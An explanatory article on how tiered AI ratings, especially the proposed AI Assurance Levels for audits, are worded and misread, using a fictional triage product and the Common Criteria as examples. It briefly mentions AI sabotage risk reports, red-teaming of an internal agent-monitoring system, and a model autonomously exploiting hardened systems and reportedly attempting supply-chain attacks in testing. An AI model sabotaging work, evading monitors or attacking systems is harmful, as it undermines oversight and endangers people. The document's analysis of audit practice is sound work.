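# How the wording of tiered AI assurance levels shapes what people believe and do

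## What AI levels, tiers and scores grade

AI rating scales grade AI systems, or the companies that build them, by numbered level, named tier, letter or percentage. Developers use these scales to decide when a model needs more protection, and legislators use them to decide which duties apply to a product. More recently, auditors have used them to state how thoroughly they have checked a company. Most of these scales date from 2023 or later, so much of the evidence on how people read such grades comes from older fields such as financial auditing and product labeling. Because the scales look alike, a reader who has learned one can easily assume that the top grade on another means the same thing, when it means something different.

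Lantern is an imagined product that hospitals use to sort emergency patients by urgency. It runs on a large general-purpose AI model and comes with four ratings. The developer has rated the underlying model "High" for biological capability, because it could give real help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon, and has put the model behind its own "level 3" safeguards. The European Union's AI Act puts emergency triage in its "high-risk" tier. An outside auditor has checked the developer's safety claims at AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed for audits of leading AI developers.

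A higher rating means something different on each scale. A higher capability level means the model can do more harm if misused. A higher safeguard level means that harm is harder to cause. A higher legal tier would take Lantern off the European market, since the tier above high-risk is for practices that the Act prohibits. A higher assurance level means only that someone examined the system more thoroughly, and the findings may be very bad. Adding the four ratings together, or counting how many are "high", therefore doesn't help a hospital manager decide whether to buy.

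### Claims, evidence and scope

Any rating is based on a claim, a statement that can be true or false, such as "Lantern's safeguards block requests for help with weapons". Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, logs and interviews with staff. Assurance is justified confidence in the claim, based on evidence that someone has checked. It describes how well supported a conclusion is, whether that conclusion is favorable or unfavorable. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

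Their own examples are mostly favorable, which they explain by noting that the company works with the auditor and can fix problems before anything is published. If AI audits follow the same pattern, most published high-assurance conclusions will be favorable. Readers will then see a real pattern and wrongly conclude from it that a high assurance level means a safe company.

A rating's scope is the set of systems, versions, risks and dates it covers, and it is probably the part most easily lost when people repeat the rating. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which reports on whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests and warned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public deployment.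 The results are evidence about the models' capability, and anyone who quotes them as a verdict on the product customers use has unknowingly changed the scope.

An audit's scope can also go out of date. Developers keep changing the instructions, filters and tools around a model even when the model stays the same, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Lantern's auditor examined the model through the developer's interface. If the hospital has since connected Lantern to its patient records, nobody has checked that setup at any assurance level.

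### The five kinds of rating

A capability level grades what an AI system can do, usually something dangerous, and the boundary between two levels is a capability threshold. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reduced its scale to two thresholds: High, for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model, if suitably equipped, can find unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, without a human directing every stage.

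A safeguard level grades the protections around a system. The best-known example is ASL-3, one of the AI Safety Levels of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ASL-3 protections include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), controls on which trusted users may bypass those classifiers, continual testing for ways around them, and security measures.

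Capability and protection levels do not have to rise together. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for models that could stand in for world-leading specialists in making new ones. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that cross the first threshold, and to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses for models that cross the second. A reader who knows only that a model has ASL-3 protections therefore cannot tell which of the two abilities it has. With Astra, both levels rose at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, announced the Critical rating and, because of it, significantly stronger protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next model,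 sensibly puts capabilities and safeguards under separate headings.

A risk tier is usually a legal category. It assigns duties to a system based on the system's use or potential harm, but does not show whether the developer has met those duties. Lantern is high-risk because hospitals use it for triage; the same model would not be high-risk if it were used to draft the hospital newsletter. Legal categories can also depend on facts that have little to do with a company's own view of danger. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its statutory obligations, OpenAI says that its own scale may define catastrophic risk differently and, unlike the legal framework, does not depend on compute thresholds (cut-offs based on how much computation was used to train a model).

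An assurance level grades how thoroughly someone checked a claim, and so how much confidence the conclusion deserves. A conformance score is a number or letter that shows how fully a product or company meets a list of requirements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes such scores in its AI Safety Index, where a panel of outside reviewers gives each major AI company letter grades. These grades depend on the list as much as on the company, so removing an item or doubling its weight can change them even if no company has done anything differently.

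| Kind of rating | Current example | Who assigns it | What a higher rung means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability | OpenAI, for its own model | The system can do more dangerous things |
| Safeguard level | ASL-3 protections | Anthropic, for its own models | Stronger protection around the system |
| Risk tier | "High-risk" in the EU AI Act | The Act sets the categories; the provider normally works out which one applies | Stricter legal duties, up to prohibition |
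| Assurance level | AAL-1 | The auditor, on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed | A more thorough check |
| Conformance score | Letter grade in the AI Safety Index | The Future of Life Institute's reviewers | The company meets more of the list |

The mixture of directions is partly inherited from other fields. Auditors in other industries offer either limited assurance or the higher level, reasonable assurance, and both terms describe the auditor's work. Biosafety levels 1 to 4, which US health agencies codified in the 1980s, grade a laboratory's containment, and biologists have a separate list of risk groups for the microbes. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, and at first used one number for both the model and its containment. The US Defense Department's "Orange Book" of 1983 similarly graded a computer system's security features and the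 depth of its evaluation on a single scale. The international Common Criteria later separated the two and gave depth of evaluation its own seven levels.

### Order without distance

Nearly all of these ratings are ordinal scales, which rank things. The distances between levels need not be equal, and often nobody has defined them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification in 1946, separating ordinal scales from those on which equal steps mean equal amounts, such as temperature in degrees.

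The AALs are a clear case of levels that are not evenly spaced. An AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, AAL-2 takes months, AAL-3 takes several years and AAL-4 is continuous. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the price at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

Because the levels form an ordinal scale, their numbers show only order, and an average of them depends on which numbers were chosen. Suppose one company has two audits, at levels 1 and 4, and a rival has two, both at level 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3, so the rival looks better checked. If the top level were called 10 instead of 4, the order would be the same, but the averages would be 5.5 and 3, and the first company would look better checked with the same audits. The statement that AAL-2 gives twice the assurance of AAL-1 also depends on the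 numbering. Renumbering doesn't affect which of two audits was more thorough, which level is a company's lowest, or how many of its systems reach level 3 or better.

The same level name can also mean different things in different risk categories of one framework. In biology, a model is High under OpenAI's framework if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known threats. In AI self-improvement, High means an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. These two thresholds have no common measure, so a High rating in both areas does not mean the model is equally dangerous in both, though readers could take a headline such as "High in two of three categories" to mean that it is.

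AI capabilities may not fall into natural levels. Until March 2025, Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each next level by the time it built models at the current one. It then dropped the promise because capability thresholds, in its words, "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Abilities in biology, hacking and AI research advance at different speeds, so someone has to decide where to set the thresholds for each and which thresholds should share a level number. Those decisions may be reasonable, but two models at the same level can still differ by more than two models on either side of a threshold.

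### Four readers, and what each decides

A buyer wants to know whether to purchase the product, and on what conditions. For the hospital, the useful facts about Lantern are the scope of the audit and the duties that come with the legal tier. The model's biological capability matters far more to the public than to the emergency department. Investors and insurers are in a similar position to the buyer, because they have money at stake and can't inspect the system themselves. Brundage and colleagues also list them among the people who need reliable checks on AI companies.

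A user makes a smaller decision many times a day. The nurse at the desk has to judge whether to accept Lantern's ranking of the next patient or look again. None of the four ratings was made for that purpose, but a nurse who has heard that the system "passed an audit" may well let that influence the decision.

Policymakers decide which duties should apply to which AI systems, so they need ratings that mean the same thing across companies. Capability and safeguard levels mostly lack this consistency at present because each developer defines its own.

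The developer often assigns the level as well as reading it, and treats it as an instruction about which safeguards to build and whether to release the system. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

For all four, the belief a rating produces is separate from the action it prompts, as Astra's history shows. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. This weak belief, reached the night before on a few days of results, still led OpenAI to pause any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and to monitor every use in which the model acts on its own. By September 1, OpenAI was more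 certain and rated Astra Critical. Two days later it released the model broadly, citing the stronger protection it had built in the meantime. OpenAI became more permissive as it grew more certain of the danger, though someone who knew only the rating would have expected it to become more restrictive.

A rating can also change what people do without changing what they think. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Those customers lose the tool however they interpret the word "Critical". A hospital whose purchasing rules require AAL-1 will insist on it even if nobody there could explain what it means. A shift in sales after a new label appears is therefore poor evidence that buyers understood the label.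 Buyers who explain a label correctly in a survey may also go on buying as before.

### The expectation gap and calibrated trust

The expectation gap is the difference between what readers think a report guarantees and what its authors say it supports. The term comes from financial auditing. Brundage and colleagues write that the public tends to believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a narrower mandate. Lantern's buyers could misunderstand its audit in the same way. The manager reads "independently audited, AAL-1" and concludes that an expert has certified the product as safe, but the auditor spent only a few weeks on one system, largely took the company's statements at face value, and had no real way to detect deliberate concealment.

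Developers' own commitments can also create such a gap. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund discuss Anthropic's earlier promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. A footnote let the company relax its protections if competitors were not matching them. Williams and Freund write that many people nonetheless appear to have read the promise as binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some lost trust in its other commitments when it dropped this one in February 2026. Their account of the public reaction is informed but not based on a survey. They add that people still disagree about how strong the original promise was, so unclear wording may explain part of the gap.

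Closing the gap means calibrating people's trust in AI, so that it rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is, rather than increasing it. A nurse with calibrated trust in Lantern checks its rankings less often for the kinds of patient it handles well and more often for the kinds it gets wrong. A label that made the nurse equally confident in every ranking would raise trust but make it less calibrated.

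An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests how fine-grained the adjustment may have to be. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested one underlying version of the model in several safeguard configurations between October 26 and November 13, before the public release. With the outer layer of biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in SecureBio's test on evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. A well-informed reader's trust in the model's own refusals should therefore have dropped sharply and then recovered within about three weeks, but this one test gave that reader no reason to change their trust in the complete product.

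## Stating what an assurance level claims

A reader who sees only a label such as "AAL-1" gets a rough idea of how thoroughly an auditor looked, but not of what the auditor examined or found. Lantern's auditor could have worked at AAL-1 and concluded that the model's safeguards hold, that they fail, or merely that the company has a sensible procedure for approving releases. Anyone who writes or quotes the level therefore has to state the claim it applies to.

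### What the four levels involve

Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) combines a length of time, a depth of access and a set of methods. Access is cumulative, so an AAL-3 auditor also sees everything available at the two lower levels. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. Their readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment beginning soon.

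| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor does | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, sometimes a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through the developer's interface, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Runs private tests, makes limited attempts to break the safeguards, interviews key staff | Now |
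| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and of decisions; staff in several departments | Repeats a sample of the company's own tests, compares written policy with practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full inner workings of all models; training data; any process or decision | Monitors continuously, reviews major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027 |
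| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company; physical sites at short notice | Uses several independent teams, tests hardware for tampering, tries to defeat the monitoring itself | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, basic failures of the safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor will probably miss abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out, undisclosed systems, and anything the company deliberately hides. The paper's sample conclusion is suitably modest. After three weeks of testing through the interface, the auditor reports "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

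At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. In the areas examined, that is enough to catch negligence, cherry-picked test results and policies that staff don't follow. The auditor still assumes that those areas are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud can go unnoticed. In the sample conclusion, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for one deployment.

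AAL-3 covers the whole company by default. The auditors can detect most concealment, including major training runs that the company has not disclosed. They could miss a deception that compromises the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties, or hardware that someone tampered with before delivery. Their sample conclusion is that they can see all major training runs and deployments, and that records of computing use show no hidden run above an agreed size. According to Brundage and colleagues, a reader who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

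AAL-4 is meant for that reader. Its standard comes from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat, and it could be used, for example, to check a safety agreement between the United States and China. The auditors should be able to find even fairly small hidden training runs and secret copies of a model that lack its safeguards. In the sample conclusion, they confirm that a company has kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". Entirely new methods of evasion or unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography could still defeat the auditors.

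These sample conclusions concern a system's abilities, a release procedure, a company's training runs and its compliance with an agreement. The scale therefore measures breadth as well as depth. When a company moves from AAL-1 to AAL-2, its auditor usually supports a broader claim, not the same claim with more confidence. Someone who assumes the two results are about the same claim will misread both.

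It is also somewhat unclear whose confidence the level describes. Brundage and colleagues define it in their main text as the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, but in their glossary as the confidence that a skeptical outsider can have. An AAL-2 auditor who trusts the company may be very sure of a conclusion that an outsider has little reason to accept, because the audit assumed good faith. The glossary's definition is more useful to readers because, under it, the auditor must state what an outsider would have to take on trust.

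### Audits so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI models, checked the argument in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic released the two documents together. Anthropic's report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own initiative. It puts the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe in this way at "very low, but not fully negligible".

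METR named the claim and the models it covered, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also recorded that Anthropic extended the claim to future models within a stated scope, and that the company had supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials. METR could not have declared an AAL because the scale did not exist yet. The classification came from a later paper with three METR staff among its authors, so it isn't an outsider's judgment. The review also fits AAL-1 only loosely, because the standard engagement tests one system, while METR reviewed a written argument about two models, including their use inside the company.

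Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no audit that states its own AAL, though they could have missed one. The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), outside evaluators had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which is closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. Chief executives of leading AI companies had recently committed to hosting assessors with employee-like access.

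A first declared assurance level may come from AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI audits. AVERI does not aim to become a regular auditor, but Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

Real engagements may not fit the packages neatly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Three weeks is typical of AAL-1, but access to a company's internal security systems is not, so any single level would describe that work poorly.

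### True findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about the system they examined and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which occurs when someone treats a partial or simplified picture, such as a test of one component alone, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four types and consider these errors likely in AI, partly because auditors tend to examine what is easy to inspect instead of what matters most for risk.

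"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an audit covers only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. Developers also have experimental versions, previews for partners, models adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Lantern's auditor may have examined a well-guarded model while the developer's engineers use a much less restricted one every day.

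"Configuration drift" is a difference between the setup the auditor tested and the one people use. For example, a hospital causes it by connecting Lantern to its patient records after the audit.

Safe parts can also make an unsafe whole, which the paper calls "non-compositional safety and security". A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help with it across separate chats, or inside a program that chains many steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities can be low-risk behind strong controls, so an alarming result from testing the model without those controls may mislead as badly as a reassuring one.

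The last type, "boundary mismatch", concerns security. A company might protect its public interface with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the model files poorly guarded. A thief who copies those files can run the model without those safeguards. The risk is realistic, as thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

At AAL-1, the auditor knowingly accepts that several of these errors are possible. AAL-2 removes some configuration drift, because the auditor verifies that the tested model is the one customers get, and AAL-3 narrows the remaining possibilities to a small, well-defined set. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together before reaching a confident verdict on the company. The hardware matters because unexplained computing use may point to an undisclosed model.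 An auditor who can't investigate that broadly can still avoid the error by making a narrower claim, as long as the people who quote it keep it narrow.

### When the better-checked system is riskier

Even a correctly scoped level does not show which of two systems is safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system A has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw before anyone checks it, and system B has a 60% chance. An auditor runs a check on A that would catch half of such flaws, and finds nothing. A check on B that would catch 90% of them also finds nothing. Neither check ever raises a false alarm.

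Of 100 systems like A, 20 have the flaw. A's check catches 10 of them, so 90 systems get a clean result and 10 of those, or 11%, are flawed. Of 100 systems like B, 60 have the flaw. B's check catches 54 of them, so 46 systems get a clean result and 6 of those, or 13%, are flawed. After a clean result, system B is slightly more likely to be dangerous than system A, even though its check was far more thorough.

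The same sum works in odds. The odds of a flaw after a clean result equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the share of flaws that the check misses:

- System A: 20/80 × 0.5 = 0.125, a probability of 11%.
- System B: 60/40 × 0.1 = 0.15, a probability of 13%.

An assurance level concerns only the second factor. With these two checks, B remains the riskier system whenever its starting chance is above about 56%. The thorough check was still well worth doing, because A's weaker check would have left B at 43%.

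This reversal could be common. Brundage and colleagues suggest higher levels for the risks that worry people most and for cases where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. If the industry takes that advice, a high AAL will often mark a system that gave people good reason to worry. Buyers who treat the level as a safety score would then tend to prefer the more worrying systems.

Both systems so far had clean results, but the thorough check would find a flaw in 54 of every 100 systems like B. Those 54 reports would carry the same assurance level as the 46 clean ones. The auditor could also be more certain of a failing result than a passing one. Because the check has no false alarms, a system that fails certainly has the flaw, while one that passes still has a 13% chance of having it. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit could, in principle, find very poor safeguards with high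 assurance. For systems like B, that is the more likely outcome, at least until the developer fixes the problem.

In a real audit nobody knows these percentages, and a flaw in one system may do much more harm than a flaw in the other. The auditor can still help readers make a rough estimate by reporting any concerns that existed before the check and the kinds of flaw the check would probably miss.

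### The Common Criteria precedent

Buyers of computer products have had a scale of this type for decades. The Common Criteria standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL1 to EAL7), which grade only the rigor of a security evaluation. EAL4, for example, is officially titled "methodically designed, tested, and reviewed". Other documents, often a "protection profile" for that type of product, describe the security functions and the product's intended environment. A product with modest security functions can therefore earn a high EAL.

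In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received EAL4, a certificate that it "heavily touted", according to RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The protection profile made generous assumptions. It suited a networked computer only if the whole network operated under the same constraints and management, as TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) pointed out when Microsoft gained further certificates. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course page, translates such assumptions into everyday advice to keep the machine off the internet, not run email, and install software only from developers you trust completely.

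People still took the level as a grade of the product. A discussion of the certificate on a cryptography mailing list had the subject line "Windows 2000 declared secure", though whoever wrote it may have been joking. One participant asked for a formal description of what an EAL4 device could do that an EAL3 device could not. Another replied that the number specifies only assurance, meaning which processes people followed and how rigorously. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, agreed (Shapiro, 2002, *Windows 2000 declared secure*).

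Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* became a standard reference in these arguments. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, complained that would-be experts linked to it whenever the Common Criteria made news on the technology site Slashdot. Jarvis thought that Shapiro was broadly right and that people often overstate what an EAL shows about a product's security.

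Vendors had a commercial reason to encourage the misreading. A comment on the TaoSecurity post quotes marketing in which Secure Computing, a security vendor, describes its EAL4+ certificate as "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings". The plus sign means only that the evaluation included at least one requirement beyond the standard EAL4 set, which does not show that the product resists attack better.

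Later, when Windows Server 2003 and SuSE, a version of the Linux operating system, both held EAL4+, Microsoft itself objected in *The importance of Evaluated Configuration* that a simple checklist would show a tie even though the Windows evaluation had covered more of the jobs a server does. Microsoft was trying to beat a competitor, but its point about scope is sound.

Some critics instead understated what the levels show. The METU page claims that an EAL4 rating reveals nothing about the quality of the software, but evaluators at EAL4 do test the product and look for vulnerabilities. Shapiro partly blamed the standard's own community for the confusion. In Shapiro's view, its members modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were because they feared that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

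All of this evidence comes from vendors, specialists and people arguing online, so it shows that some buyers made the mistake but not how many. The case carries over fairly well to AALs, which also use a number for the depth of a check and leave the findings to a longer document. AALs may be even easier to misread, because higher levels also cover more of the company. Readers will be right that a higher number means more than extra effort, but they may wrongly guess that it also means more safety.

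### How others restated the levels

Press accounts of the AAL proposal were broadly right about time and access but tended to leave out the qualifications. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, compared Level 1 to the external evaluations that AI companies already commission. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices" and report that most evaluators get no more access than ordinary users. Someone who read only Kahn could conclude that companies already meet the recommended starting level. Kahn also described Level 4 as sufficient for international agreements, without mentioning that Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible at the time.

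*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly presents the levels as a measure of the auditor's confidence, but says that AAL-2 audits "would reveal" negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice. The original paper claims only that an AAL-2 audit can detect these problems in the areas it examines. The article also omits the paper's lists of what each level cannot detect, so a clean AAL-2 result looks like proof that no such problems exist.

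gu-log's blog post *No Standards for AI Auditing?* (2026) compares the levels to medical examinations, with AAL-1 as a quick checkup. The comparison works well because people know that a checkup can reveal a problem. But the post also describes AAL-4 as a way to detect whether the AI is lying, when the definition concerns deception by the company. The confusion is understandable, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors will eventually have to deal with deceptive AI systems as well.

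Some of the loss begins in the paper itself. Its executive summary says that at the highest level auditors "can rule out the possibility of materially significant deception". The detailed section cautions that no verification regime gives absolute guarantees, but journalists and busy officials are more likely to read the summary. These few texts show what writers dropped or changed, but finding out what their readers came to believe would require a survey.

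The abbreviation is also confusing because AAL already stood for Authenticator Assurance Level in computer security, a US government grade for how reliably a login process confirms that the right person is signing in. A hospital's contract could ask for AAL2 logins and an AAL-2 audit, two labels that differ only by a hyphen. The full phrase "AI Assurance Level" had also appeared earlier, with a different meaning, in a paper on aircraft fuel use. Brundage and colleagues learned of both overlaps after writing most of their paper and describe them as unintentional.

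Authors use "assurance" to mean different things. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean a constructive review of an AI system and the process behind it, throughout the system's life. The paper treats an audit as one part of that review, and as more backward-looking and punitive. Its method includes a matrix that grades how well a system follows best practices. A reader who knows the term from this paper might reasonably expect an assurance level to be a grade of the system.

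### What a level statement needs

A reader can interpret a level correctly if it comes with the claim, the scope, the evidence, the untested assumptions and the date. Brundage and colleagues ask for most of this in the full audit report, including any exclusions and the reason for each, such as a company's refusal to give access. For the public summary, they list only the scope, the level and the conclusions. Elsewhere they write that published findings also need to state the assumptions that connect the part examined to the whole company. Including those assumptions is better because few outsiders could work them out from the level alone.

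The claim should be something that could turn out to be false, which excludes "the system is safe" unless the auditor defines "safe". The scope should name the version and setup, the risks, and the obvious things that the auditor left out. The evidence should distinguish what the auditor tested directly from what the company supplied. The assumptions are whatever the auditor accepted without checking, and a skeptical reader should look at them first.

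A date is most useful with a version number and a rule for when the conclusion lapses. METR (2026) did this well in reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It tied its first review to the February 11 text and its second to the March 3 text, and promised an update if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that certificates downgrade automatically after a material change.

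For Lantern's audit, a complete statement could be as short as the one below. "AAL-1" is shorthand for the statement's evidence and assumptions, and doesn't indicate the claim's content or the date.

| Item | Example for the model behind Lantern |
|---|---|
| Claim | Standard methods of attack did not get the model to help a novice make a known biological weapon. |
| Scope | Version 4.1 with the filters that customers get. We did not examine Lantern's ranking of patients, any hospital's installation or the company's other models. |
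| Evidence | Three weeks of our own tests through the developer's interface, four staff interviews, and internal documents that the company selected. |
| Untested assumptions | Customers receive the version we tested. The company's account of its training is complete. Nobody set out to deceive us. |
| Date | March 20, 2026. The conclusion lapses if the company changes the model or its filters. |

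## Choosing names and numbers for the levels

Most people who pass on a rating repeat only its name, so the name has to make sense without its claim, scope and date. The writer of a scale can identify each level by a number alone, an adjective, a short descriptive name, or a full sentence instead of a name.

Bare numbers show order at a glance, work in any language and carry little emotion. But they do not show which end is better, so readers tend to assume the direction of scales they already know. AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, could mislead staff at an American hospital, where a Level I trauma center is the most capable kind and triage nurses using the Emergency Severity Index give a 1 to the most urgent patients. A number also does not show how many levels there are, although "Level 3" sounds modest on a scale of ten and alarming on a scale of three.

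A newcomer can tell from an adjective such as "High" or "Critical" that something is serious, but the word also has meanings from other fields. Security specialists' standard scoring system, which runs to 10, already labels individual software flaws High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. When OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical, Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* warned a security company's readers that the word was not that kind of severity rating.

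A descriptive name shows what a level is about. Google DeepMind has a level called "Cyber uplift level 1", where uplift means the extra help a model gives an attacker. Such names are harder to misunderstand, but they are longer, and people shorten them. The Common Criteria gave each of its levels a descriptive title, but vendors advertised their products as "EAL4".

A full sentence can convey more about a model than a name or number can. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. That conclusion specifies the ability, the target and a condition. But a policymaker can't easily rank the next model against such a description, or write a rule that takes effect when a model meets it.

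### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind mean by "critical"

OpenAI defines its two levels separately for each type of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against targets that are "reasonably hardened" against attack, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many important, hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

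High also requires strong safeguards before release, and Critical requires them both before release and during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development". These definitions do not make Critical a permanent ban on release.

"High" is an odd name for the lower of the two levels on OpenAI's scale. It made more sense before April 2025, when the scale also had Low and Medium. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) correctly called High the second-highest level, but by then it was also the lowest.

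The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical" for capability levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures to reduce it. The only such level in cybersecurity is for models that help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Reaching it prompts a review of the safety argument before an outside release.

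Google DeepMind's "critical" level is the point where special precautions start, so it is probably closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. A policymaker who reads that a Google DeepMind model has reached a critical capability level and an OpenAI model has reached High could easily rank them the wrong way round.

### The Critical rating of Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it gave the model the same Critical rating as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI based the earlier rating partly on tests in which experts directed GPT-6 Astra at a hardened web browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both, and it combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web file. This evidence bears most directly on the first condition, although that condition refers to "many" systems and these tests covered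 two products.

Outside tests support the rating, though the meaning of "hardened" leaves some doubt. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports setting the model 226 hacking challenges on real systems. The model solved 86, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Whether a model is Critical therefore depends partly on how much protection a target needs before it counts as hardened.

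The AI Security Institute (AISI) result is more relevant to the second condition. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the newer model succeeded in 12 runs and the older in 11. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

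AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. That is a fair reading, because the models completed an attack on a well-protected target without help and did more than follow known methods. However, the test used one simulated network with no security team watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore show little about "many" real systems, but a model needs to meet only one of the threshold's two conditions.

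### How the word reached readers

News reports often changed "critical capability" to "critical risk". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and called this a designation. A Reuters story from the same day also used "capabilities" in its first sentence, but Asharq Al-Awsat ran it under the headline *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*. On September 1, Axios used both phrases in one article.

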